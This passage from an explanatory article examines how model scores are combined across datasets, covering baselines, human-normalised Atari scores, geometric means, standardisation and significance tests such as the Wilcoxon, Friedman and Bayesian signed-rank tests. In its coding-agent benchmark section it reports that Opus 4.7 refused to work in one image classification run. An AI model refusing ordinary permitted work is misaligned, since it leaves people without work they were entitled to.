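Relative error reduction is baseline-relative improvement applied to error rates. Cutting the error from 20% to 15% is a reduction of a quarter.

### Chance and human scores

After chance correction, a point of accuracy on a balanced two-class dataset counts 1.8 times as much as a point on a ten-class one. This weighting is right for a model that either knows an answer or guesses. The correction doesn't change the relative weights of MMLU subjects, because they all have the same 25% baseline.

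Deciding what counts as guessing is difficult. On the dataset that is 99% one class, the three baselines described earlier give divisors from 50% down to 1%, so the dataset's weight in the average can vary by a factor of 50 depending on the baseline.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, compare agents on several dozen Atari video games with very different scoring systems. They usually normalise by human scores:

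human-normalised score = (agent − random) / |human − random|

A rescaled score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches the human reference. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) compares this rescaling to min-max scaling and says it makes algorithms comparable.

Under the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), one unit of normalised score is worth 12 points in Boxing, 28.8 in Breakout and about 69,500 in Private Eye. The formula treats the distance from random play to the human score as equal in all three games, but how far scores can rise above human level varies much more. A perfect Pong game ends 21–0, a normalised score of 1.18, while a Boxing match ends at 100 points, a normalised score of 8.3. Going from human level to perfection therefore raises an agent's normalised score about 40 times as much in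 Boxing as in Pong.

Rescaled scores also depend on which human sets the reference. The usual reference scores come from professional game testers, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) calls scores relative to such testers "expert" scores. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) instead calls the usual reference a beginner's and replaces it with world records on 58 games. With this change, the median score of Rainbow, a leading agent, fell from about 200% to 4.2%.

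Switching the reference from the testers' scores to the world records would leave rankings unchanged if it lowered the scores in every game by the same factor. But on the usual scale the world records have a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%, so the switch cuts the weight of some games far more than others. Scores also depend on the time limit. In easy games such as Atlantis the agent never dies, and Toromanoff and colleagues note that its score is six times higher with a 30-minute limit than with a 5-minute one.

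### Dividing by another model's score

Suppose model A has error rates of 10% and 20% on two datasets, and model B has 20% and 10%. Both average 15%. If we instead divide each error rate by the baseline's and average the ratios, using either model as the baseline gives that model a score of 1 and the other a score of 1.25, so whichever model we choose as the baseline looks better.

| | Ratio on dataset 1 | Ratio on dataset 2 | Mean ratio |
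|---|---|---|---|
| B, with A as the baseline | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| A, with B as the baseline | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

If one model has twice the other's error on one dataset and half its error on a second, the arithmetic mean of the error ratios is 1.25 whichever model is the baseline, so each model looks 25% worse than the other. The mean penalises the model that is not the baseline because doubling the error adds 1 to the ratio, while halving it subtracts only 0.5.

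Computer engineers met this problem decades ago, when they divided a computer's running time on each test program by a reference computer's time. In an example from the textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean*, the arithmetic mean makes computer A look 5.05 times as fast as B when the times are relative to A, and B look 5.05 times as fast as A when they are relative to B. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for normalised results instead, which multiplies the N ratios together and takes the Nth root.

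In the table above, 2.0 × 0.5 = 1, so the two models tie under either baseline. The choice of baseline never affects how models compare, because the geometric mean of a model's ratios equals the geometric mean of its scores divided by the geometric mean of the baseline's scores, and that divisor is the same for every model.

### Smith's reply

Smith (1988) replied in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* that a summary can be consistent and still be wrong. Smith's premise was that the ultimate measure of a computer's performance is the time it takes to do a given amount of work. One example uses three computers and two programs that do equal amounts of arithmetic.

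| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Geometric mean of times | 31.6 s | 31.6 s | 20 s |

The first two computers have the same geometric mean, although the second finishes the work in about a ninth of the time. Smith also reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace with three processors and two programs, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Processor Y was the slowest by weighted average time, at 38 against 28 and 32, but the fastest by weighted geometric mean. Smith advised adding up the times first and normalising only the total, if at all. Every total is then divided by the same number, so the choice of reference can't change the order.

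The argument works because a second spent on one program is the same as a second spent on another, so the times can be added. Error rates have no comparable total unless somebody supplies the costs of the errors, as the company did for its contracts and emails. Without those costs, there is no total to check a geometric mean against, and Smith's reply doesn't show that a plain average of error rates is any better.

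### What the geometric mean assumes

Webb, whose doubt about averaging error rates began the discussion in machine learning, summarised results with the geometric mean of the ratios of two methods' error rates. Demšar considered this of questionable use. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so Webb was still averaging, but with the logarithms of the error rates.

Demšar is right that this is still an average, but the logarithm matters because equal differences on the log scale represent equal ratios. If a mistake on one dataset is β times as serious as elsewhere, multiplying both models' error rates by β leaves their ratio unchanged. The geometric mean therefore ranks the models in the same order whatever the β's are, while the plain mean may not.

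The geometric mean does this by ignoring the costs, which is a drawback for anyone who knows them. In the earlier example, model A had error rates of 1% and 30%, and model B had 2% and 28%. The geometric means of the errors are 5.5% for A and 7.5% for B, so A ranks ahead whatever the mistakes cost. But the company with the contracts and emails would save money with B if a contract mistake cost €700.

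The geometric mean also depends on whether we describe the same results as errors or as accuracies.

| | Errors | Geometric mean of errors | Accuracies | Geometric mean of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 30% | 5.5% | 99%, 70% | 83.2% |
| B | 2%, 28% | 7.5% | 98%, 72% | 84.0% |

Classifier A can have the lower geometric mean error across datasets while classifier B has the higher geometric mean accuracy. This can happen because going from 1% to 2% error doubles the number of mistakes but removes only about 1% of the correct answers. Someone who prefers a geometric mean still has to decide whether to compare proportional changes in error or in accuracy.

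Dehghani and colleagues suggest the geometric mean as a remedy for plain averages that favour tasks with more room for improvement, but they overlook that it works only on error rates. On accuracies it makes the problem worse, because a percentage point counts three times as much on a task where models score 30% as on one where they score 90%, and the first task has more room for improvement. On error rates, a point counts seven times as much on the second task, at 10% error, as on the first, at 70%.

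Demšar mentions a simpler way to allow for the difficulty of a problem, which is to divide the difference between two models by the average of their two scores. This treats both models alike, so neither is the baseline. But the divisor changes with every pair, and three models can then beat each other in a circle:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 20% |
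| C | 20% | 10% | 5% |

A's error minus B's, divided by the average of the two, is −0.67, +1.20 and −0.67 on the three datasets. These add up to −0.13, so A has the lower error by this measure. B beats C and C beats A by the same amount. Because these results form a cycle, the formula can't rank the three models, though it suits a comparison of two.

### Scores near zero

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. Ratios can also be undefined. In Demšar's comparison of two versions of C4.5, both had an AUC of 1.000 on the mushroom dataset, so the ratio of their shortfalls from a perfect score is 0/0.

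Search engine researchers know the problem from geometric mean average precision, or GMAP, which evaluators introduced in 2004 to reward systems that do consistently well across topics. Raising average precision from 0.001 to 0.002 on one topic counts as much in GMAP as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 on another, although few users would notice the first improvement and everybody would notice the second. This weighting is useful if the aim is to stop systems from neglecting hard topics, and *Exploring Evaluation Metrics* (2008) found that GMAP handles differences in difficulty between topics.

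Evaluators avoid zeros by adding a small constant to every score before taking logarithms, and the choice of constant can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A scores 0 and 0.5 on two topics, and system B scores 0.01 and 0.1. With a constant of 0.00001, B's geometric mean is about 14 times A's. With a constant of 0.01, A's geometric mean is higher, at 0.061 against 0.037 after the constant is subtracted from both.

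*Score Aggregation Techniques in Retrieval Experimentation* reports that an adjusted geometric mean gave more consistent system rankings than the arithmetic mean when many topic scores were close to zero. It also reports that standardising the scores achieved this improvement more consistently.

### Min-max scaling and z-scores

Min-max scaling gives the best model on each dataset a 1 and the worst a 0, which treats the gap between them as equal on every dataset. With only two models, one gets 1 and the other gets 0 on each dataset, so a model's average is the fraction of datasets it wins. AUCNPR, from the section on precision-recall scores, uses the same formula with the best and worst possible rankings, so it does not depend on which models are compared.

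Adding a third model can change the range used to rescale each dataset, so a bad result from a model that nobody would choose can decide the order of the other two. Suppose a model with errors of 10% and 29% joins A (1%, 30%) and B (2%, 28%). The range on dataset 1 is then nine points, so B's one-point deficit there hardly matters, and B wins by 0.94 to 0.50. If the third model's errors are 1.5% and 60% instead, the range on dataset 2 is 32 points, so B's two-point advantage there hardly matters, and A wins by 0.97 to 0.50.

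A z-score uses the spread of all the models instead of the two extremes. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Score Standardization for Inter-Collection Comparison of Retrieval Systems*, proposed it for search engines, where each topic plays the part of a dataset. They wanted to compare systems that different researchers had tested on different collections. The method has two steps:

z = (score − μ) / σ

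standardised score = Φ(z)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a group of systems' scores on the topic, and Φ is the normal distribution function from the AUC formula, which puts the result between 0 and 1. Rescaling prevents easy topics from inflating scores and topics on which systems vary widely from dominating the average.

Urbano, De Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *A New Perspective on Score Standardization*, point out that Φ assumes normally distributed scores. Sakai's later replacement for Φ, 0.15z + 0.5 cut off at 0 and 1, in effect assumes a uniform distribution. Urbano and colleagues propose using the actual distribution instead, so that a system's standardised score is essentially the share of reference systems that score no higher on the topic.

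They tested the methods on two sets of results from TREC, a series of evaluation workshops for search systems. One set had 110 systems and 99 topics, and the other had 61 systems and 149 topics. They drew 50 topics at random 10,000 times and ranked the systems on each draw. Every form of standardisation ranked the systems differently from raw scores. When they compared rankings from two separate sets of 50 topics, standardised scores generally agreed better than raw scores did. Tests between different systems on different topics also detected about twice as many differences with standardised scores as with raw scores.

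The agreement between topic sets is good evidence that standardisation makes rankings more stable. The larger number of detected differences is weaker evidence, because it counts as a success only if we assume that every pair of systems really differs. Urbano and colleagues also look for a low correlation with the raw ranking as a sign that standardisation has an effect, but shuffling the systems at random would also produce a low correlation.

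None of these results shows that one standard deviation is worth the same on every topic. With z-scores, a 0.1-point lead on a dataset with a standard deviation of 0.1 points counts as much as a 10-point lead on one with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the models differ on the first dataset only by chance, standardizing magnifies those chance differences. The standard deviation also depends on the reference group, and Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how large that group must be for stable results.

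### Outliers are a separate problem

A summary that resists extreme values can still combine scores measured in unequal units. The best-known example again comes from Atari. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, criticised papers for reporting mean and median scores without allowing for the small number of training runs behind them. They recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), a trimmed mean that discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

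*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still averages human-normalised scores over 26 games in this way, because agents master Breakout, Boxing and Krull so easily that these games would inflate a plain mean.

The choice of summary can change which agent comes out ahead. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) ran seven agents three times on each of 56 games. These are the human-normalised results for four of them:

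| | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 16.55 | 2.33 | 3.17 |
| IMPALA-Macro | 18.01 | 2.36 | 2.69 |
| PPO | 4.47 | 1.73 | 1.90 |
| R2D2 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 1.55 |

IMPALA-Macro beats IMPALA on the mean and loses on the IQM. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap on either measure, so variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the reversal. The mean weights enormous scores on a few games much more heavily than the IQM does. R2D2 likewise beats PPO on the mean but not on the median or the IQM. The agent the paper introduces came first on all three measures.

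Discarding the extremes can also hide improvement. An agent that went from very poor to mediocre on the hardest games would gain nothing on the IQM if those scores stayed in its lowest quarter.

The middle half still consists of human-normalised scores, so all the doubts about the human reference remain. Even the median depends on the reference. Suppose A scores 10, 20 and 60 on three games and B scores 15 on each. If the reference score is 10 on every game, A has the higher median ratio, 2 against 1.5. If the reference scores are 5, 40 and 1, B has the higher median ratio, 3 against 2.

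The median isn't harder to manipulate than the mean. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult reasoning tasks, Gordienko and colleagues found that a developer must typically train on 12 tasks to top a ranking by the median and 13 to top one by the mean.

### Seven research challenges

Rescaling by a baseline remains common where tasks use different metrics. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI coding agents a single graphics card and 40 to 120 minutes to train a model for each of seven tasks, which range from predicting Shakespeare's next character to classifying forest types. A plain average of the scores would make no sense because three tasks use accuracy, while the others use bits per byte (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better), mean squared error, AUC and a measure of overlap between image regions.

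Kampa and colleagues therefore divide each improvement over a simple training script by that script's score, and average the seven fractions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average (+0.302), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (+0.293), GPT 5.5 (+0.287) and Claude Opus 4.6 (+0.281).

The baseline determines how much each task counts. The script's accuracy on image classification was only 34.3%, and Opus 4.7 reached 69.0%, a relative improvement of 101%. That task accounted for 48% of Opus 4.7's total. Forecasting electrical transformer temperatures accounted for 1%, because the script's error was already 0.384 and Opus 4.7 only reduced it to 0.376.

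When scores are divided by a baseline's score, a weak baseline raises a task's weight in the average if higher scores are better, because the divisor is small, and lowers it if lower scores are better, because the divisor is large. Relative improvement on an error measure can't exceed 100%, while relative improvement on accuracy can.

The published scores are detailed enough to recompute the ranking under other choices. The second column of figures below uses the results of another agent, Kimi K2.6, as the baseline. The third keeps the original script as the baseline but, where higher scores are better, measures the shortfall from a perfect score, so that every task's result is a relative error reduction.

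| | Published | Kimi K2.6 as baseline | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.302 | 0.052 | 0.440 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.293 | 0.040 | 0.431 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.287 | 0.041 | 0.433 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.281 | 0.033 | 0.423 |

Opus 4.7 stays first under both, while GPT 5.5 overtakes Sonnet 4.6. The geometric mean of the ratios, which doesn't depend on any baseline, gives the same new order.

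The overall winner depends on the choice of baseline. The baseline script for labelling image regions scored 0.660, helped by pretrained weights that the rules allow only on that task. Sonnet 4.6 was the best agent on the task. If a weaker script had scored below about 0.245, the task would have counted enough to put Sonnet 4.6 first overall.

The gap between the top two agents is also not much larger than the variation between runs. Opus 4.7 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 0.009, and a change of one standard deviation in Opus 4.7's image classification accuracy (1.8 points over its valid runs) would change its total by about 0.0075. The averages leave out failed runs. Opus 4.7 refused to work in one of its five image classification runs, and Sonnet 4.6 had no valid score in two of its five runs on the Shakespeare task.

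Kampa and colleagues also rank the agents by their best run on each task. Opus 4.7 leads GPT 5.5 by 0.000008 in that ranking. Each baseline score comes from a single run of a script, and if the script for labelling image regions had scored 0.662 instead of 0.660, GPT 5.5 would have come first.

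## Comparing models by wins and ranks

Rescaling sets how much a point on each dataset is worth. Researchers can try to avoid making that choice by using less information from the scores, such as only which of two models did better on each dataset. Statistical tests for comparing models across datasets differ in how much of this information they use, so they also differ in how commensurable the scores must be.

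| Test | Models compared | What it uses from each dataset | What must be comparable between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Two | The size of the difference | The sizes of the differences |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Two | Where the difference falls when all are sorted by size | Which of two differences is larger |
| Sign test | Two | The winner | Nothing |
| Friedman test | Three or more | The order of the models | Nothing |

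Each test starts from the null hypothesis that the models are equally good. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%.

Demšar's AUCs for the two versions of C4.5 show how the tests work. The datasets run from the smallest difference to the largest:

| Rank by size | Dataset | Difference | Tuned | Untuned |
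|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Lung cancer | 0 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| 1.5 | Mushroom | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3.5 | Iris | −0.005 | 0.931 | 0.936 |
| 3.5 | Adult (sample) | +0.005 | 0.768 | 0.763 |
| 5 | Ionosphere | +0.006 | 0.888 | 0.882 |
| 6 | Liver disorders | +0.007 | 0.668 | 0.661 |
| 7 | Breast cancer | −0.008 | 0.591 | 0.599 |
| 8 | Voting | +0.009 | 0.981 | 0.972 |
| 9 | Breast cancer Wisconsin | +0.017 | 0.971 | 0.954 |
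| 10 | Wine | +0.021 | 0.978 | 0.957 |
| 11 | Primary tumor | +0.022 | 0.962 | 0.940 |
| 12 | Cmc | +0.033 | 0.661 | 0.628 |
| 13 | Rheum | +0.047 | 0.666 | 0.619 |
| 14 | Lymphography | +0.063 | 0.838 | 0.775 |

### The paired t-test

Write d for the difference between two models' scores on a dataset, N for the number of datasets and s for the standard deviation of the N differences. Then

t = (mean of d) / (s / √N)

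For the two versions of C4.5, the mean difference is 0.0155 and s is 0.0204, so t is 2.85. With 14 datasets, any t above 2.16 is significant at the 5% level, so the tuned version is significantly better by this test.

The t-test requires commensurability just as a plain average does, because it tests the difference between the two averages. Two of the 14 datasets, lymphography and rheum, account for about half of that difference (0.110 of a total of 0.217), so its size depends heavily on how much weight a point of AUC should carry on those two.

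A very large win can also make the t-test less likely to detect an improvement. If the tuned version had scored 1.000 on lymphography, its average lead would have grown from 1.6 points to 2.7, but t would have fallen to 1.72, which is not significant. The outlier raises the standard deviation more than it raises the mean.

With fewer than about 30 datasets, the test also requires the differences to follow a normal distribution. Demšar points out that researchers can't check this, because tests for normality rarely detect departures from it in samples that small.

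### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon test replaces the differences with their ranks:

1. Sort the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The smallest gets rank 1, and equal differences share the average of their ranks.
2. Add up the ranks of the datasets that the first model won, then the ranks of those that the second model won. Split the ranks of tied datasets evenly.
3. Compare the smaller sum, T, with a table of critical values. A small T means that one model won nearly all the datasets on which the difference was large.

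The tuned version's sum is 93 and the untuned version's is 12 (7 for breast cancer, 3.5 for iris and 1.5 from the ties). With 14 datasets, T must be 21 or less to be significant at the 5% level, so this difference is significant. For larger numbers of datasets, researchers can use a normal approximation:

z = (T − N(N + 1)/4) / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24)

The result is significant if z is below −1.96. Here it is −2.54.

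A perfect score on lymphography would not have changed T, because the difference on that dataset already has the highest rank. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test for two models partly for this reason, and writes that it assumes commensurability "only qualitatively". A larger difference counts for more, but the test ignores how much larger it is.

The result can depend even on this weaker assumption. Suppose a point of AUC is worth more on breast cancer and iris, the two datasets where the tuned version did worse, than on the other twelve. The t-test stops being significant when a point on those two is worth about 3.2 times as much, and the Wilcoxon test when it is worth just over 4.1 times as much. In this example, the Wilcoxon test is only slightly less sensitive to unequal units than the t-test.

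The test also assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their median. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, advise choosing between the Wilcoxon test and the sign test depending on whether this assumption is plausible. It isn't plausible for a model that often wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot.

Demšar compared the tests by drawing ten datasets from a pool of forty, a thousand times for each pair of algorithms and each setting. Some settings made the draw more likely to include datasets that favoured one algorithm. The Wilcoxon test found significant differences more often than the t-test in almost all cases, which suggests that outliers or non-normal differences weaken the t-test on real data. The sign test found far fewer significant differences. Demšar did not measure how often each test was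 right, because the tests assume different kinds of commensurability, so what counts as a difference varies between them.

### The sign test

The sign test only counts wins. If two models are equally good, each should win on about half the datasets, so the number of wins follows the same distribution as heads in N coin tosses. Demšar splits tied datasets evenly, because a tie is evidence that the models are equal. The tuned version won on ten datasets and tied on two, so it gets 11 wins out of 14.

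Demšar's table of critical values counts 11 wins out of 14 as significant at the 5% level, but the exact probability of a split at least that uneven is 5.7%. The table's threshold matches a normal approximation:

N/2 + 1.96 × √N/2 = 10.7

An exact test requires 12 wins. Dropping the two ties instead of splitting them leaves 10 wins out of 12, which has a p-value of 3.9%. Whether the result is significant therefore depends on how the researcher treats the two ties.

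The sign test's result doesn't change if the units differ between datasets. But the test has low power, so it often misses real differences. Suppose one model would beat another on 70% of all datasets. The exact test has only a 16% chance of finding a significant difference with 14 datasets, and it needs about 50 for an 80% chance.

With five datasets, neither the sign test nor the Wilcoxon test can reach the 5% level. Even if one model wins all five, both tests give a p-value of 2/32, or 6.25%. The t-test can reach it, but only because it uses the sizes of the differences and assumes they are normally distributed.

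Some researchers count only the wins that are significant on the individual dataset, because the others could be luck. Demšar rejects this with an example in which algorithm A beats algorithm B on all of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Luck could explain any one of those wins, but not all 1,000 of them.

### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

With many models, testing every pair separately produces false alarms. Seven models form 21 pairs, so about one test would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if all the models were equally good. The usual solution is to run a Friedman test to check whether the models differ at all, then a post-hoc test to look for the pairs that differ.

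The Friedman test ranks the k models on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and averages each model's ranks over the N datasets. Writing R for a model's average rank, the statistic is

χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × [sum of R² over the models − k(k + 1)²/4]

If the models were equally good, every average rank would be near (k + 1)/2 and χ² would be small. Demšar uses a corrected version, because the original finds too few differences:

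F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²)

For two models, the Friedman test is equivalent to the sign test.

Demšar applied the Friedman test to four variants of C4.5. One tuned the minimum number of examples per leaf, one tuned a confidence setting that affects pruning, one tuned both, and one tuned neither. The mean AUCs below are averages of the columns in Demšar's table.

| Variant | Average rank | Mean AUC |
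|---|---|---|
| Both tuned | 1.964 | 0.827 |
| Leaf size tuned | 2.000 | 0.820 |
| Confidence tuned | 2.893 | 0.809 |
| Neither tuned | 3.143 | 0.805 |

The average ranks give χ² = 9.28 and F = 3.69. F exceeds its critical value of 2.85, so the four variants are not all equally good.

The Nemenyi test then compares each pair of average ranks with a critical difference:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

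The value of q comes from a table and rises with the number of models. For four models at the 5% level it is 2.569, which makes the critical difference 1.25 on 14 datasets. The largest gap in average rank, between the best and worst variants, is 1.18, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any pair, even though the Friedman test found a difference somewhere among the four. With the same average ranks on 16 datasets, the critical difference would have been 1.17, and the gap between the best and worst variants would have been significant.

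Demšar reached different conclusions from the same ranks with other post-hoc tests:

| Test | Comparisons | Variants significantly better than the untuned one |
|---|---|---|
| Nemenyi, 5% level | All six pairs | None |
| Nemenyi, 10% level | All six pairs | Both tuned; leaf size tuned |
| Bonferroni-Dunn, 5% level | Each variant against the untuned one | Both tuned |
| Holm, 5% level | Each variant against the untuned one | Both tuned; leaf size tuned |

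Testing only against the untuned version requires three comparisons instead of six, so the threshold for each can be less strict. This is legitimate if the researcher chose that question before seeing the results. Bonferroni-Dunn divides the 5% equally among the three comparisons. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/3, the next with 5%/2 and the last with 5%, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The p-values here are 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607, so the first two are significant under Holm's method.

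The choice of procedure also matters when researchers do want to compare every pair. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, compared five classifiers on 30 datasets, which gives ten pairs. The Nemenyi test found significant differences in four pairs, Holm's method in five, Shaffer's method in six and the Bergmann-Hommel method in eight. Shaffer's method uses the fact that some combinations of hypotheses are impossible. If models 1 and 2 differ, for example, model 3 can't be equal to both. The Bergmann-Hommel method applies the same logic more thoroughly.

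These methods all use the same average ranks but limit false alarms differently. A more powerful method finds more differences in rank, but it can't show whether those differences matter.

### Critical difference diagrams

Demšar introduced the critical difference diagram, a compact way to present these results. It shows each model's average rank on a horizontal line, with the best rank at the right. A bar above the line shows the critical difference, and thick lines join groups of models whose average ranks differ by less than that.

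In the C4.5 example at the 10% level, the critical difference is 1.12. One thick line joins the untuned variant to the one with only the confidence setting tuned, and a second joins that variant to the two best ones. The data are not sufficient to place this middle variant in either group. Demšar calls it statistical nonsense to say that it belongs to both, because the two groups differ from each other. At the 5% level, one line would join all four variants, but this would not show that they are equally good.

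According to Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023), these diagrams are now ubiquitous in research on classifying time series, such as heartbeat recordings. Many newer diagrams replace the Nemenyi test with a Wilcoxon test on each pair of models and Holm's correction, partly because the Nemenyi result for two models can depend on which other models are compared. The models' positions still show average ranks, but the thick lines depend on a test that also ranks the differences between models by size. Two models can therefore be far apart on the diagram and still share a line.

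### What ranks leave out

Demšar writes that average ranks "by themselves provide a fair comparison of the algorithms". In the C4.5 example, the four variants have the same order by average rank as by mean AUC. But the top two variants' ranks add up to 27.5 and 28 over the 14 datasets, so a change of one place on one dataset could have reversed their order. The variant with both settings tuned beat the other on six datasets, lost on five and tied on three. It has a clearer lead on mean AUC because its wins were mostly larger than its losses.

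Averaging ranks also treats every step in rank as equal. On the adult dataset, the best variant leads the second by 0.027 and the second leads the third by 0.003, but each gap counts as one place. On the voting dataset, two variants have an AUC of 0.975 to three decimals, but one ranks a place above the other. Ranks are ordinal numbers, so Stevens's warning about averaging such numbers applies to them too.

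Wins and ranks ignore the size of each difference, so a model with many tiny wins and a few large losses can rank well. If model A beats model B by 0.1 points of accuracy on 12 datasets and loses by 10 points on two, A has the better average rank, even though its mean accuracy is about 1.3 points lower.

| Method | Which model is ahead | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, with a t-test | B, by 1.3 points | No (t = 1.37) |
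| Wilcoxon test | A, by 78 to 27 | No |
| Sign test | A, by 12 wins to 2 | Yes (p = 0.013) |

A's average rank is 1.14 and B's is 1.86, but ranks discard the size of each difference. A hospital would probably want B if A's two losses came from large, representative groups of patients. If each of those two datasets had only ten test examples, a 10-point loss would be a single mistake, and ignoring its size would be sensible.

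Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues make the same complaint. In their example, one model has a 90% chance of a trivial loss to another and a 10% chance of a major gain over it. They expect many people to prefer the first model, although the second has a much better average rank.

The sign and Friedman tests can establish which model tends to win without assuming that scores are commensurable across datasets. But using the result to choose a model assumes that a win on one dataset is worth as much as a win on another. This is also an exchange rate between datasets, and it gives a 0.1-point lead the same value as a 10-point lead, which few people would choose if they knew what the points were worth.

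Comparing models by wins or ranks loses information about the size of their differences, and the p-value doesn't recover it. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. ROCKET led InceptionTime by an average of 0.41 points, with a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.155. H-InceptionTime led InceptionTime by less, an average of 0.33 points, but with a p-value of 0.049. A reader who saw only which result was significant would probably guess that the second lead was larger.

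Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also doubt that these p-values predict anything about new datasets, because researchers usually develop algorithms and choose settings on the benchmark itself, and nobody draws a fresh set of datasets afterwards. They therefore recommend reading the p-value only as a description of how strongly the existing results favour one model.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

Ten years after recommending the Wilcoxon test, Demšar joined Benavoli, Corani and another colleague in arguing that machine learning should abandon significance tests (*Time for a Change*, 2016). They object that researchers often misread a p-value as the probability that one model is better than another. They also argue that no two models are ever exactly equal, so with enough datasets any difference becomes significant, however small.

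They propose a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test that gives probabilities for three outcomes: the first model is better in practice, the second is better in practice, or the two are practically equivalent. For accuracy, they count models as practically equivalent if they differ by less than one percentage point. The test has four steps:

1. Take the difference in accuracy on each dataset, and add one artificial dataset with a difference of zero.
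2. Give the datasets random weights that add up to 1. The artificial dataset gets about half as much weight as a real one on average.
3. Average the differences for every pair of datasets, including each dataset paired with itself. Multiply the two datasets' weights, and add the product to the total for whichever of the three outcomes the average falls under.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 150,000 times. The probability of an outcome is the share of repetitions in which it has the largest total.

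Benavoli and colleagues used the test to compare classifiers on 54 datasets. Averaged one-dependence estimators (AODE) and hidden naive Bayes both refine naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. J48 is a decision-tree program, and grafted J48 is a variant of it.

| First model vs second | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes vs AODE | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
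| AODE vs hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| AODE vs J48 | 0.077 | 0.911 | 0.026 | 0.063 |
| J48 vs grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The last row shows the advantage of the Bayesian test most clearly. The Wilcoxon test found a highly significant difference between J48 and its grafted variant, but the difference was too small to matter. In the second row, the Bayesian test gives a 96% probability that the two models are practically equivalent, which a p-value of 0.654 can't show.

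These probabilities, such as the 90% for AODE over naive Bayes, are easy to misread as the chance that one model will win by more than a point on a new dataset. In the published differences, AODE leads by more than a point on only 24 of the 54 datasets, naive Bayes does on 3, and the two are within a point of each other on the other 27.

Benavoli and colleagues also describe a Bayesian sign test, which counts the datasets in each group. With those counts, it would give a roughly 70% probability that practical equivalence is the most common outcome. The signed-rank version favours AODE because it averages the differences over pairs of datasets, so a very large lead on one dataset can bring a pair's average above the one-point margin even when the lead on the other is small.

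### One margin for every dataset

The one-point margin brings back the assumption that differences are commensurable across datasets, which the Wilcoxon test mostly avoids. Without a margin, only the sign of each pair's average matters, and the difference with the larger absolute value determines that sign. So the test uses only the order of the differences, as the Wilcoxon test does. With a margin of one point, the size of the average matters too. A 10-point win on one dataset and a 7-point loss on another average to a 1.5-point win, which counts as a practical advantage. This is valid only if a point is worth the same on both datasets.

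The margin also treats a one-point difference as equally unimportant on every dataset. A fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 99.1% is within the margin, although it means nine times as many mistakes. On a dataset with 50 test examples, one prediction changes accuracy by two points, so two models that differ on a single example can be outside the margin. Benavoli and colleagues say in a footnote that 1% seems reasonable for classification and that other values may suit other domains, but they don't discuss whether 1% suits every classification dataset.

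The size of the margin can change the conclusion. These are the counts for naive Bayes and AODE under three margins:

| Margin | AODE ahead by more | Within the margin | Naive Bayes ahead by more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 33 | 17 | 4 |
| 1 point | 24 | 27 | 3 |
| 2 points | 16 | 37 | 1 |

AODE is ahead on most datasets with a half-point margin, and most datasets are practical ties with a two-point margin.

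Benavoli and colleagues prefer a second method, a hierarchical model, when there is time to run it. It uses the results of every cross-validation run, so it can allow for noisier estimates on some datasets. It gives AODE a 46% probability of being practically better than J48 and a 51% probability of being equivalent, whereas the signed-rank test gives a 91% probability that AODE is practically better. But like the t-test, the hierarchical model requires commensurable differences, because it assumes that the true differences on all datasets come from one distribution and estimates the centre of that distribution in accuracy points.

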